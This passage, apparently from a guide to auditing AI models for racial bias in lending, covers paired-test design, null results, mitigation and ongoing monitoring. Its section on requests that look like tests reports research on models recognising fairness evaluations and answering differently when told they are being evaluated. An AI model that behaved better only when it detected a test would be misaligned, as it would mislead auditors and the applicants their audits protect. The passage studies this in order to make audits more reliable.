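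There is a reasonable case that the advantage is real. It has the same direction as Lukk's result, four of the five models also showed it in hiring, and an auditor who had planned only the lending comparison would have called it significant. It is also about 1% of the rating scale's range, as was the advantage for Black applicants that Chupilkin found on a 0-to-100 scale. However, the loan ratings come from only 12 credit files.

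If the advantage is real, it is equivalent to one extra point for about one application in 22. The models' yes-or-no loan decisions showed no significant difference. A lender that uses the ratings only to sort clear approvals from clear denials might never notice an effect this small, but one that approves everyone rated 4 or above should check applicants near that cutoff.

### What a null result can rule out

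A study can find no significant gap because none exists or because the study was too imprecise to detect one. The detection floor is the smallest true gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study.

An equivalence test asks directly whether the data exclude a gap large enough to matter. The researchers choose a margin in advance, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran used the largest ranking gap that Lukk had reported, 0.067 positions. The last column below is 1.645 times the standard error, which is how far the 90% interval extends on each side of the estimate:

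| Rankings | Standard error (positions) | Detection floor | Reach of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, with extra data | 0.027 | 0.074 | ±0.044 |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.132 | ±0.077 |
| Medical triage | 0.083 | 0.232 | ±0.137 |

In hiring, the estimated difference between Black and white names was 0.008 positions, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.05. That interval lies inside the margin, so the result excludes a gap of 0.067 positions in either direction. In lending, the interval extends 0.077 positions each way, so it would not fit inside the margin even if the estimate were zero. The lending result neither shows a ranking penalty nor excludes one of the size Lukk reported. By the same arithmetic, a lending study would need about four times as many rankings to have a good chance of determining whether a penalty of that size exists.

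The hiring result also has a weakness, because the researchers collected most of the rankings after seeing that their first sample was inconclusive. They disclosed this and kept the extra data out of the 36 planned comparisons. In all three fields, the tests on ratings ruled out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's 0.09 points.

Researchers can also check an analysis by adding a disparity of known size to the data and trying to recover it. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, the analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19. For gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the intervals included zero. The analysis can therefore detect large gaps, but not gaps as small as the ones in dispute. The check also can't show whether the models associated the names with the intended groups, which the study did not measure.

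### Ties and the order of applicants

Vohra and Ravikiran let the models give equal ranks. The models tied every set of four applications that differed only in the race a name suggested, and every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Requiring a strict order for otherwise identical applications would have produced arbitrary answers, and such a requirement may partly explain Lukk's reversal.

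Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 among appeals. When the appeals differed only in the race their names suggested, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different circumstances, equal splits almost disappeared and the average gap between white and other names rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that comparing identical applications understates bias.

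That conclusion is plausible, but the size of the increase is hard to interpret. Lukk averaged the gaps ignoring their direction, so random differences between models' answers raise the average instead of cancelling out. Equal splits contain no such differences. A placebo comparison, using names from only one racial group, would show how much of the $121 arises without any racial signal.

The order of the applications also affected the rankings. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). An auditor who always put the white applicant first could therefore find a larger gap than Lukk's ranking penalty even if the model ignored race. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by placing each group equally often in each position.

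Being listed first improved placement in the rankings by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) mistakenly describes this effect of list order as a difference between rating and ranking. The study found no clear difference between ratings and rankings.

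### When a request looks like a test

If models behave better when they recognise a fairness test, an audit could miss a disparity that appears in ordinary use. To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for:

| Request | Called a fairness test, from a list of purposes | Called a fairness or bias test, in the model's own words |
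|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names from different races | 100% | 89% |
| Varied applications, names from different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied applications, names from one group (placebo) | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always recognised open comparisons. They chose "fairness" just as often for the placebo as for disguised comparisons, so the high figures for disguised comparisons come mainly from offering "fairness" as an answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also found in *EvalDetectBench* that recognition is hard to measure, because a question that works well on one model can do little better than guessing on another.

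Evidence is mixed on whether models answer differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers and found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. Both findings could be true, because an explicit warning may prompt a model to be careful in a way that a passing suspicion does not.

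Vohra and Ravikiran's results don't show that recognition caused the ties. The models also tied the sets that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described them as fairness tests just as often as the racial sets. Identical content might be enough to explain the ties.

A lender can largely avoid the problem by showing the model one applicant at a time in the lender's usual prompt. When shown a single application, no model described it in its own words as a fairness test. Stating the applicant's race in the prompt makes a test more obvious, and may have contributed to Claude 3 Opus's refusals in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues.

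### Reasoning settings

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Vohra and Ravikiran turned this off wherever they could, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's service didn't allow it. When they repeated the hiring ratings on two models with reasoning on, the advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The change could be chance, because the new interval, −0.071 to 0.088, includes the original estimate. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also turned reasoning off for the GPT-5 models it tested. Neither study can replace a test with the lender's own settings.

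### Giving every group the same applications

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false disparity. In a follow-up, they reworded the instructions to see whether this changed the hiring ratings. With one version, the models appeared to rate Black names 0.32 points below white names, reversing the small advantage Black names had in the main experiment.

The choice of sample was responsible, not the new wording. The follow-up used only some combinations of names and profiles, and the method for choosing them had paired Black names with weaker candidates. Under the original instructions, the profiles with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with white names 3.39. When the researchers compared the two wordings on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. A new sample that gave each group equal shares of every application confirmed this.

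An auditor can easily mistake differences between loan files for differences in how a model treats racial and ethnic groups. Suppose an auditor has 12 loan files and assigns white, Black, Hispanic and Asian names to them in rotation. Because 12 is divisible by four, each file gets a name from the same group every time the auditor goes through the stack, and repeating the process a thousand times wouldn't change that. The auditor can check for this problem by comparing the average credit score and debt-to-income ratio of the files assigned to each group, which should be identical.

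The calculation can also create a disparity. Morla and colleagues compared six groups defined by race and sex, and at first divided the gap between the highest and lowest group by the difference between two runs of the same request. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is, on average, about 2.25 times the gap between two. An early draft of their study reported a ratio of 2.4 as a substantial disparity, but nearly all of it came from comparing six numbers with two.

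The corrected analysis covered 34 combinations of model, field and prompt. Four of the hiring combinations showed a consistent difference between groups, with white men's names scoring lowest by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. None of the lending combinations showed a consistent difference.

### Reconciling the lending studies

The main paired tests in lending differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | Signal | Format | Finding |
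|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo (2024 version) | Stated race, name or city | Approval and interest rate | Black approvals 8.5 points lower with stated race and 1.3 with names; no significant gap with cities |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Five open models from 2024 | Stated race | Interest rate | Black applicants' rates 5 to 32 basis points higher with fuller files |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Four small open models | Neighbourhood's minority share | Approval and denial reasons | Average denial gaps of 0.6 to 12.0 points against minority neighbourhoods |
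| Tripathy and Buckmann | Three open models from 2024 and 2025 | Name | Approval | No gap |
| Morla and colleagues | Claude Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B | Name | Approval and a price tier from 1 to 5 | No significant difference after correction |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models current in 2026 | Name | Rating, approval and ranking | No significant difference after correction; Black names rated 0.045 points higher |

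The strength of the signal probably explains much of the conflict. Bowen and colleagues kept the model and basic prompt the same, and the gap still depended heavily on the signal.

A model's age can matter as much. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave 14 models the same job applications and instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, while none of the 13 later models significantly favoured them. This is strong evidence that newer models can behave differently in the same test, although the test covered hiring rather than credit approval.

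The studies in the lending table can't separate the two explanations, because those that stated the applicant's race used models from 2024 or earlier, and the study of 2026 models used only names. Running the stated-race test from Bowen and colleagues on current models would help separate them.

Two mortgage studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, but only one found a gap, so the model's age can't explain the conflicting results. Agarwal and colleagues used neighbourhoods and real denied applications without credit scores, while Tripathy and Buckmann used names and invented applications with credit scores. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Adding credit scores to the neighbourhood test would show whether the model was using the neighbourhood to fill in missing information about risk.

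### A checklist for judging someone else's audit

- **Model and settings.** Look for the exact version, prompt and reasoning setting. If the lender uses different ones, treat the result as a reason to run a new test.
- **Task.** A test of approvals does not cover document checks, summaries or chat.
- **Signal.** Find out whether the model saw a name, a stated race or something else, and whether anyone checked that it associated the signal with the intended group.
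- **Applications.** Every group's names should appear on the same files. Count the distinct files and names, not only the requests.
- **Order and ties.** If the model saw several applicants together, each group should appear equally often in each position, and the results should include ties.
- **Placebo.** Names from one group, compared with each other, show how large a gap arises by chance.
- **Planned comparisons.** Ask how many comparisons the auditor made and which ones they chose before seeing the data.
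- **Precision.** A report of "no significant difference" needs a confidence interval. If a 2-point approval gap would concern the lender, an interval from −3 to 4 points is inconclusive.
- **Planted disparity.** The auditor should be able to recover a planted gap about as small as the one that would concern the lender.

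## Reducing a disparity and testing again

Once an audit finds a credible disparity, the lender's options depend on how much of the system it controls. Any lender can edit the loan file or the prompt, but retraining a language model or altering its activations usually requires access to its parameters.

### Removing group signals from the file

The simplest fix is to delete names, stated race and similar signals before the model reads the file. This can remove a gap that those signals cause, and it loses little useful information because a name has no bearing on repayment. Keisha Robinson's lender could replace her name with "the applicant" on every document and leave identity checks to other software. Her address is harder to remove because the lender needs it to value the house, but the model that reads her pay stubs may not need it.

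To test the deletion software, the auditor can run both versions of a paired application through it and compare the outputs. If the two texts are identical, the model has no basis for treating them differently. Any remaining difference is a demographic signal the software failed to delete, such as "keisha" in an email address.

Real files also contain signals that the auditor didn't plant, such as a college or a dialect. The lender can ask a language model to guess the race of past mortgage applicants from their edited files and compare the guesses with the race they reported. If the guesses are much more accurate than the applicants' finances alone would allow, the edited files still contain proxies for race. Deleting more text can also remove information relevant to the credit decision. Robinson's letter may contain clues to her race, but it also explains her employment gap.

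### Instructions in the prompt

Bowen and colleagues added the instruction "use no bias" just before the question. This eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-point approval gap between white and Black applicants at every level of credit score and cut the interest rate gap from 35 basis points to 14. It also lowered the average rate by about 11 basis points for white applicants and 32 for Black applicants, so a lender that adopted the instruction would have charged both groups less for the same risk.

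A more legalistic instruction to comply with ECOA and the "Fair Lending Act" worked less well. It removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap, leaving gaps of roughly 2.5 percentage points and 25 basis points.

Agarwal and colleagues had less success with four small open models. They tried three instructions: to make fair decisions that comply with ECOA, to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, and to act as a fair lending examiner. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the versions with minority neighbourhoods, under two of these instructions:

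| Model | No instruction | Ignore demographics | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near 0 | 1.8 |

The plain request for fair and lawful decisions raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

The instructions also changed the denial reasons, often for the worse. Without any instruction, the models cited "other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and racial group. The number rose to 35 with the request for fairness and 29 with the examiner role. With the request for fairness, Qwen cited "other" in 68.1% of its denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois and 41.7% of those for the matching white neighbourhoods. It also gave fewer reasons overall for the Black neighbourhoods.

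Telling Llama-3.1 to ignore demographics more than halved the gap in its decisions but created a new gap in the reasons it gave. The model began citing credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations, although the prompt contained no credit history. A lender that retested only the decisions would have considered the instruction a success.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Bowen and colleagues stated the applicant's race, an obvious thing for a model to ignore, and put the instruction right next to the question. Agarwal and colleagues gave the neighbourhood's minority share among the other figures and put the instruction in the system message, which comes before the application. Their generic chat format may also have weakened the instruction. Their results are good evidence that an instruction that works for one model may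 fail for another, but they don't cast doubt on the improvement in GPT-4 Turbo.

An instruction may also stop working when the rest of the prompt changes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a description of the company's culture, produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in models that had looked fair in simpler tests. The lender should therefore retest with the full prompt it uses in practice.

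The retest also has to be large enough to show an improvement. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the model denied only the Black-named version in 60 pairs and only the white-named version in 35, a gap of 2.5 points. Suppose the lender adds an instruction, tests 1,000 new applications and finds a split of 45 to 40. The gap is now 0.5 points and no longer significant, but the 2-point improvement has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 4.6, so the instruction may have had no effect. Testing the same applications with and without the instruction would give a more precise comparison, provided the lender did not use those applications to choose the wording.

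### Using the model only to extract facts

A lender can stop asking the language model for a recommendation and use it only to copy facts, such as income and employment dates, into a table. A conventional scoring model then assesses the loan from that table. The applicant's name can no longer influence the decision directly, because the scoring model never receives it.

The name could still affect what the language model extracts, since the tests on bank statements showed that models can label the same kind of transfer differently depending on whose name is attached. Cook and Kazinnik also warn that a summary or risk flag can bias the person who reads it. The lender should therefore restrict the model to facts that someone can check, such as "Overtime: $750 a month," and exclude judgments such as "income appears unstable."

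The main drawback is that the scoring model can't use information that doesn't fit the table, such as the reason for Robinson's employment gap. A human underwriter would have to read her letter. But errors become much easier to detect, because each extracted figure has a correct value. The auditor can change the name in a file and check that the table stays the same, then compare error rates between groups of real applicants. If the scoring model itself produces a disparity, the lender has to change that model or the rules around it.

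### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a different model or rule that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. In a disparate impact case, the person suing usually has to prove that one exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward ways of finding one require access to the trained model or much of its training data. The lender can therefore search for one much more easily than a rejected applicant can.

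Some alternatives change only one rule. Robinson's lender could count overtime income for applicants who have earned it for two years, or it could lower its minimum credit score for everyone. Suppose the lower minimum raises approvals from 60% to 70% in group A and from 42% to 55% in group B. The adverse impact ratio improves from 0.70 to 0.79, but the ratio of group B's denial rate to group A's worsens from 1.45 to 1.5, so the auditor should report both ratios. The lender should also expect more defaults, and it won't know how many until the newly approved borrowers have had time to fall behind.

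Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed about their search methods for scoring models described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity has shrunk. The method is easy to explain to an examiner, but in a complex model the remaining inputs can together stand in for the missing one. A few firms instead trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the original.

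*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, did this with 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The accuracy measure below, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter. The ratio compares approvals for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group with those for other applicants.

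| Candidate | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| Model with reweighing | 0.011 lower than without it | 0.85 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. Reweighing weights the training records so that group and repayment are no longer related in the training data. Suppose group B makes up 20% of the records and 85% of all borrowers repaid. If group and repayment were unrelated, 17% of the records would be group B borrowers who repaid. If the actual figure is 14%, each of those records gets a weight of 17/14, or 1.21.

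Whether the adversarially debiased model is a good alternative depends on what the lender uses now. If it uses the logistic regression, switching would improve both accuracy and fairness. If it uses the neural network, switching would lower the AUC by 0.027, or 3.4%, which exceeds a 2% tolerance.

The law sets no such tolerance. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) found that courts and regulators have variously asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective". HUD said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out an alternative. Black and colleagues report that business executives at lenders usually make the final decision, and that some firms accept no loss of accuracy. One interviewee objected that the same firms may let a model's accuracy fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. This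 objection is strong, because a lender that tolerates such a loss for convenience has little reason to reject a smaller one that would reduce a disparity.

A lender can sometimes avoid the trade-off by using better data. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) reported that adding cash-flow data to credit records improved both accuracy and access to credit. Switching to machine learning helped more, and combining the two worked best. Wider access doesn't guarantee a smaller disparity, so the lender would still have to compare groups.

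### When to stop searching

A search for a less discriminatory model has no natural end, because retraining the same type of model from a different random start can change its disparity. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained 5,000 models for each combination of dataset and method, and repeated this 45 times. The spread in approval-rate gaps was often about 20%, while the spread in accuracy was usually below 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average.

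A lender doesn't know in advance how much a longer search would achieve, so Hays and colleagues derived an upper limit on the expected improvement from training one more model:

limit = u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

Here u is the smallest gap found so far, t is the number of models trained, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the current best. No model can reduce the gap by more than u, so multiplying by u gives a limit on the expected reduction from training one more model. If the best gap so far is 8 percentage points and δ is 5%, this limit is 0.9 points after 61 models and 0.08 points after 1,001. The lender can stop when the limit falls below the improvement that would justify the cost of another model.

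The rule is cautious. In the experiments, it typically led to training tens more models than necessary, and it did worse on mortgage data. But each model cost only about $0.00004 to train. A lender with far more than the 3,000 records used in each experiment would pay more per model and probably find less variation.

The selected model's gap usually looks smaller than it is, because the search tends to select models that did well on the test data partly by luck. The lender should measure the gap again on applications not used in the search.

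### Retraining the language model

If the language model itself causes the gap, the lender can fine-tune it on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and have the same correct answer. This could make the model less sensitive to names. The lender needs many examples with reliable answers and has to repeat its other quality checks afterwards, because fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour.

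Training a model on financial material is no substitute for fairness training. Agarwal and colleagues found that Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited "insufficient cash" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 8 of 15 combinations. Its developers built it from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no such disparity. They weren't trying to reduce bias, so the result is little evidence of whether fairness training works.

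Training a model to disregard race could also backfire. *Aligned but Blind* attributes some of the stereotyped word associations in post-trained models to a weaker recognition of race. When the researchers altered layers 5 to 14 of Llama 3 8B so that the model represented "black" and "white" more clearly as races, an association between "black" and weapons fell from 90% to 70%. The tasks tested word associations rather than credit decisions, but the result is a reason for a lender to retest more than the behaviour it trained.

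The retest should use names and files that weren't in the training data and cover denial reasons and refusals as well as decisions. A lender with access to the activations can also repeat a steering test like the one Tripathy and Buckmann ran on Gemma. If decisions began to flip at a steering strength of 30 before retraining and 10 afterwards, the model would have become more sensitive to the internal signal, even if it passed the paired test.

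### Altering internal activations

Cook and Kazinnik tested their control vectors on five open models from 2024 with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters. They invented 197 mortgage applicants whose incomes, debts and credit scores followed the pattern of real applications from 2019. Each model set an interest rate for a Black and a white version of every applicant.

To build the vector, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence with "white" in place of "Black". They recorded the model's activations for both sentences at every layer and subtracted one set from the other. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to extract the main pattern in these differences, which gave a direction at each layer representing the change from one race to the other. During a loan decision, they multiplied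 each layer's direction by a strength s and added it to that layer's activations.

They tried values of s from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept the one that brought the two groups' interest rates closest together. The table shows the results when the prompt stated the applicant's race and included full financial details. The second column shows the average difference in the first comparison, and the third shows its average size regardless of direction, so gaps favouring different groups don't cancel out. The baselines come from separate runs and differ slightly.

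| Model | Black rate minus white at baseline (basis points) | Average size of the gap, before and after | Pairs with different rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 6.5 → 6.1 | 24 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 32.4 → 9.5 | 31 → 10 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 14.0 → 3.9 | 52 → 19 |
| Command R | 23 | 23.5 → 12.8 | 64 → 53 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 17.6 → 12.0 | 75 → 55 |

The reductions averaged about 33% across models and prompts and reached about 70% at best. The correction worked less consistently when the prompt gave a college instead of a race. With only a credit score and a college in the prompt, Mistral's average gap fell from 29.3 basis points to 16.1, but the number of pairs with different rates rose from 58 to 72.

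These reductions are probably overstated, because the researchers chose s using the same 197 pairs they used to measure the improvement. For Mistral, the best value of s also changed sign between prompts, so a lender that edited its prompt but kept the old correction might widen the gap. Cook and Kazinnik warn of side effects and recommend auditing the corrected output with a separate system. A retest should use new applicants and check that the model still ranks credit risk correctly, because two groups' rates can also converge if the model becomes less responsive to all its inputs.

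A larger practical problem is that the method corrected only one group's applications and compared the results with the other group's original results. To use it this way, a lender would have to know each applicant's race and treat applications differently based on race.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* describes an alternative called affine editing, which can treat everyone alike. It measures how far the activations extend along the racial direction and sets that amount to one fixed value. In symbols, if v is the direction scaled to length 1, h is the list of activations and c is the fixed value,

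h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv

The term h · v is the amount of the racial signal in the original activations. The edit sets this amount to c for every applicant, so the lender doesn't need to know anyone's race when making the decision. The edit removes only the information along this direction, and the model may also represent race in other ways.

### Whether a lender may use group data in a fix

Many of these fixes use applicants' group data, which in the United States may itself be disparate treatment. The risk is greatest when the data affect individual decisions, such as when a lender sets a separate credit-score cutoff for each race. For the same reason, the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited could not correct its risk model.

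Lawyers disagree more about the use of group data to train a model or to choose between finished models. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting Policy Findings* (2023) listed the use of demographic data in debiasing as a question regulators could give guidance on. When Black and colleagues did their interviews, regulators still hadn't fully approved many of these methods, and many lenders avoided them.

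Some lenders don't let the staff who build models see any demographic data. A separate team tests for disparities and may tell the builders to change a model without showing them the results, so the builders don't know what to fix. One institution gives its builders a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it because, according to a lawyer there, someone who ran 150 versions of a model could indirectly learn demographic information. Lawyers at other firms accept using demographic data to compare models after training. One engineer described using more advanced debiasing methods that worked much better than dropping inputs.

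Those who would allow such methods argue that the finished model never receives the applicant's race and applies the same rule to everyone. Black and colleagues, following the legal scholar Pauline Kim, reject the industry's view that disparate treatment law bars any use of group data in building a model. Opponents argue that the lender has still chosen a rule because of its racial effects, and that some applicants whom the old model would have approved may now be denied. This objection is stronger against a model tuned to reach a particular approval ratio than against one that drops an input with no predictive value.

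The July 2026 amendment to Regulation B made methods for reducing disparities less attractive for loans other than mortgages, because it removed one reason to reduce a disparate impact but left the risk of a disparate treatment claim. The safest changes are ones a lender could justify without group data, such as correcting income errors or counting reliable overtime.

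## Repeating the audit after deployment

An audit result applies to the model, prompt and applicants that the auditor tested. Suppose a lender corrects its model in January, and a retest finds no gap in decisions between applications with typically Black names and those with typically white names. If the vendor replaces the model in March, the January result is weak evidence about the decisions the lender makes in April.

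### What makes an earlier result lapse

A new model version is the clearest reason to test again. Vendors can change a model without notice, as may have happened between the two tests of GPT-4 Turbo by Bowen and colleagues. A lender can reduce this risk by renting a dated version that the vendor promises not to alter, but vendors eventually withdraw old versions.

A lender needs to test the model again after editing the prompt, even if the edit has nothing to do with fairness. If the lender asks for shorter summaries, for example, the model might drop the sentence that explains an applicant's employment gap. A new data source also calls for a new test because it can introduce proxies for protected traits. If the lender replaces monthly totals with full bank statements, the model also receives records of donations to churches and transfers to relatives abroad, which can indicate religion and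 national origin.

A change in the applicant pool can change the approval gap even when the model stays the same. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with high credit scores and 30% of those with low scores, regardless of group. If an advertising campaign reduces the share of group B applicants with high scores from 30% to 20%, group B's approval rate falls from 45% to 40%. The paired test may also need new files to cover the range of applicants the lender now sees.

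Staff may also start to override the model unevenly. In the earlier example of uneven overrides, the final denial rates of 17.5% for white applicants and 22.5% for Black applicants differ by 1.25 standard errors, which chance could easily explain. The override rates of 30% and 10% differ by 2.5 standard errors, so an auditor who tracks overrides separately can notice the problem much sooner.

### A schedule of tests

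A lender can run a paired test before a change reaches any applicant, while an outcome audit has to wait for real decisions. A reasonable schedule uses both:

| When | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Before any change to the model, prompt or data sources | Runs the paired test on the old and new versions, including denial reasons and refusals |
| Every month | Repeats the paired test on the version in use, to catch changes the vendor didn't announce, and updates the approval rates by group |
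| Every quarter | Compares override rates, missing documents and the mix of applicants between groups |
| Every year | Runs a full outcome audit with controls for credit risk, adds new repayment records, and replaces some of the paired-test files |

The paired test should use the same files each time, because this makes changes easier to detect. In the earlier test of 1,000 pairs, the disagreements split 60 to 35 against the Black names, a gap of 2.5 points. Suppose a new version of the model produces a split of 85 to 37 on the same files, a gap of 4.8 points. The auditor compares the two versions file by file and finds that the result moved against the Black name in 50 pairs and in its favour in 27. McNemar's formula gives a p-value of about 0.009, so the gap has very probably grown. If the auditor had tested the new version on 1,000 different files and found the same split, the p-value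 for the change would have been about 0.12.

Reusing the same files lets any peculiarity in them affect every run. If the first 1,000 files exaggerated the gap, repeating the test each month would reproduce the error and make it look well established. People who write the prompts may also tune them to files they have seen. The auditor should keep the files away from those people and add a few hundred fresh ones to each major test.

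### How long a gap takes to show in real decisions

Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B, and receives 300 applications from each group every month. The standard error of the gap after one month is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 300 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 300) = 0.040, or 4.0 points

The 6-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the true gap is 6 points, a test on one month's data has about a 32% chance of detecting it. After four months there are 1,200 applications from each group, which halves the standard error to 2.0 points. A 6-point gap is then about 3 standard errors, and the chance of detecting it is about 84%.

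Most lenders would have to wait longer. Robinson's lender receives about 390 personal loan applications a year from Black applicants. Even with five times as many white applicants for comparison, a 6-point gap would take almost two years to reach 3 standard errors. A small lender therefore has to rely mainly on paired tests to judge each new version.

Combining months can also hide a new gap. If eight months pass with no gap and a new prompt then creates one of 6 points, the combined gap after the ninth month is only about 0.7 points. The auditor should start a new count at every significant change and keep the old one for the annual audit.

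### False alarms

An auditor who tests each month's decisions separately at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the lender treats both groups identically. Testing all six comparisons in the worked audit scope each month means 72 tests a year and, on average, between three and four false alarms.

Testing the running total each month causes fewer false alarms, because each total includes most of the same data as the one before, but the chance of at least one in twelve months is still about 20%. Researchers who check the results of a medical trial before it ends have the same problem, and they solve it by requiring stronger evidence at every check. For twelve monthly checks of one comparison, a threshold of about 2.6 standard errors keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5%. In the example, a gap that stays at 6 points would cross 1.96 standard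 errors in the second month but 2.6 only in the fourth, so the higher threshold would delay detection by two months.

The adverse impact ratio needs a statistical test as well. If both groups' true approval rate is 60% and a lender receives 300 applications from each group per month, there is still about a 6% chance each month that the ratio will fall below 0.90. The chance of at least one such month in a year is about 50%.

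### Thresholds for action

The lender should decide before testing which results will lead to an investigation, a correction or a suspension. An investigation can start on fairly weak evidence because it costs applicants nothing. Suspending a model is more disruptive, so it calls for evidence that the gap is large as well as real. The figures below are only an illustration:

| Action | Paired test | Real decisions |
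|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Gap, or change since the last version, significant at the 5% level | Gap above 2.6 standard errors and adverse impact ratio below 0.90 |
| Correct | Gap appears again in fresh files | Investigation traces the gap to an error, a rule without a good justification or uneven overrides |
| Suspend | The whole 95% confidence interval lies above 2 points | The cause is still operating and the lender can't correct it promptly |

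These rules apply whichever group is worse off. Under them, the old version's gap of 2.5 points would lead to an investigation and probably a correction, but not a suspension, because its interval runs from 0.6 to 4.4. The new version's gap of 4.8 points has an interval from 2.7 to 6.9, so the lender should not deploy that version.

The 0.90 threshold shouldn't be the only reason to investigate real decisions. At a lender that approves nearly everyone, the ratio can stay above 0.90 even when denial rates differ greatly between groups.

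Suspending the model only works if the lender has another way to review applications. Restoring the previous version is the quickest option if the vendor still offers it. Otherwise underwriters have to review the files without the model's suggestions. The auditor should check those decisions too, since they may also produce a disparity.

### Who audits, and with what access

A lender's own staff can run the monthly tests, but they shouldn't report to the people who built the system or whose bonuses depend on loan volume. An outside auditor is more independent, but a lender that hires the auditor can choose a lenient one or narrow the audit's scope. It helps if the auditor picks the tests. The agreement to monitor the online lender Upstart, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), let the monitor choose the tests after consulting the parties.

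The auditor needs to send test files through the same model, prompt and document software that the lender uses. For outcome audits, the auditor also needs applications, decisions, repayment records and the best available information on applicants' groups. The auditor needs advance notice of changes just as much. A CFPB plan required Upstart to report significant changes to its model before making them and to test periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy by group.

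For every application, the lender should record the model version, the prompt, the text the model received, its answer, the underwriter's decision and the reason for any override. Without the version number, an auditor can't tell which decisions came before a model change. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, which is too short for an audit of repayment on three-year loans. The audit's own records should include the planned comparisons, every result and what the lender did in response.

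Lenders publish very little about their repeat audits. A lender that voluntarily discloses a confidential self-test can lose the protection Regulation B gives that test, and detailed results may reveal how the model works. A useful public summary would still give the period, the version tested, the thresholds, the gaps between groups with their confidence intervals, and the corrections made. The test files should stay secret so that nobody can tune a model to pass the tests.

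### The monitoring of Upstart

Upstart runs a platform through which partner banks lend to consumers. The platform uses a machine-learning model (not a language model) whose inputs include the applicant's education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly minority students paid more for loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

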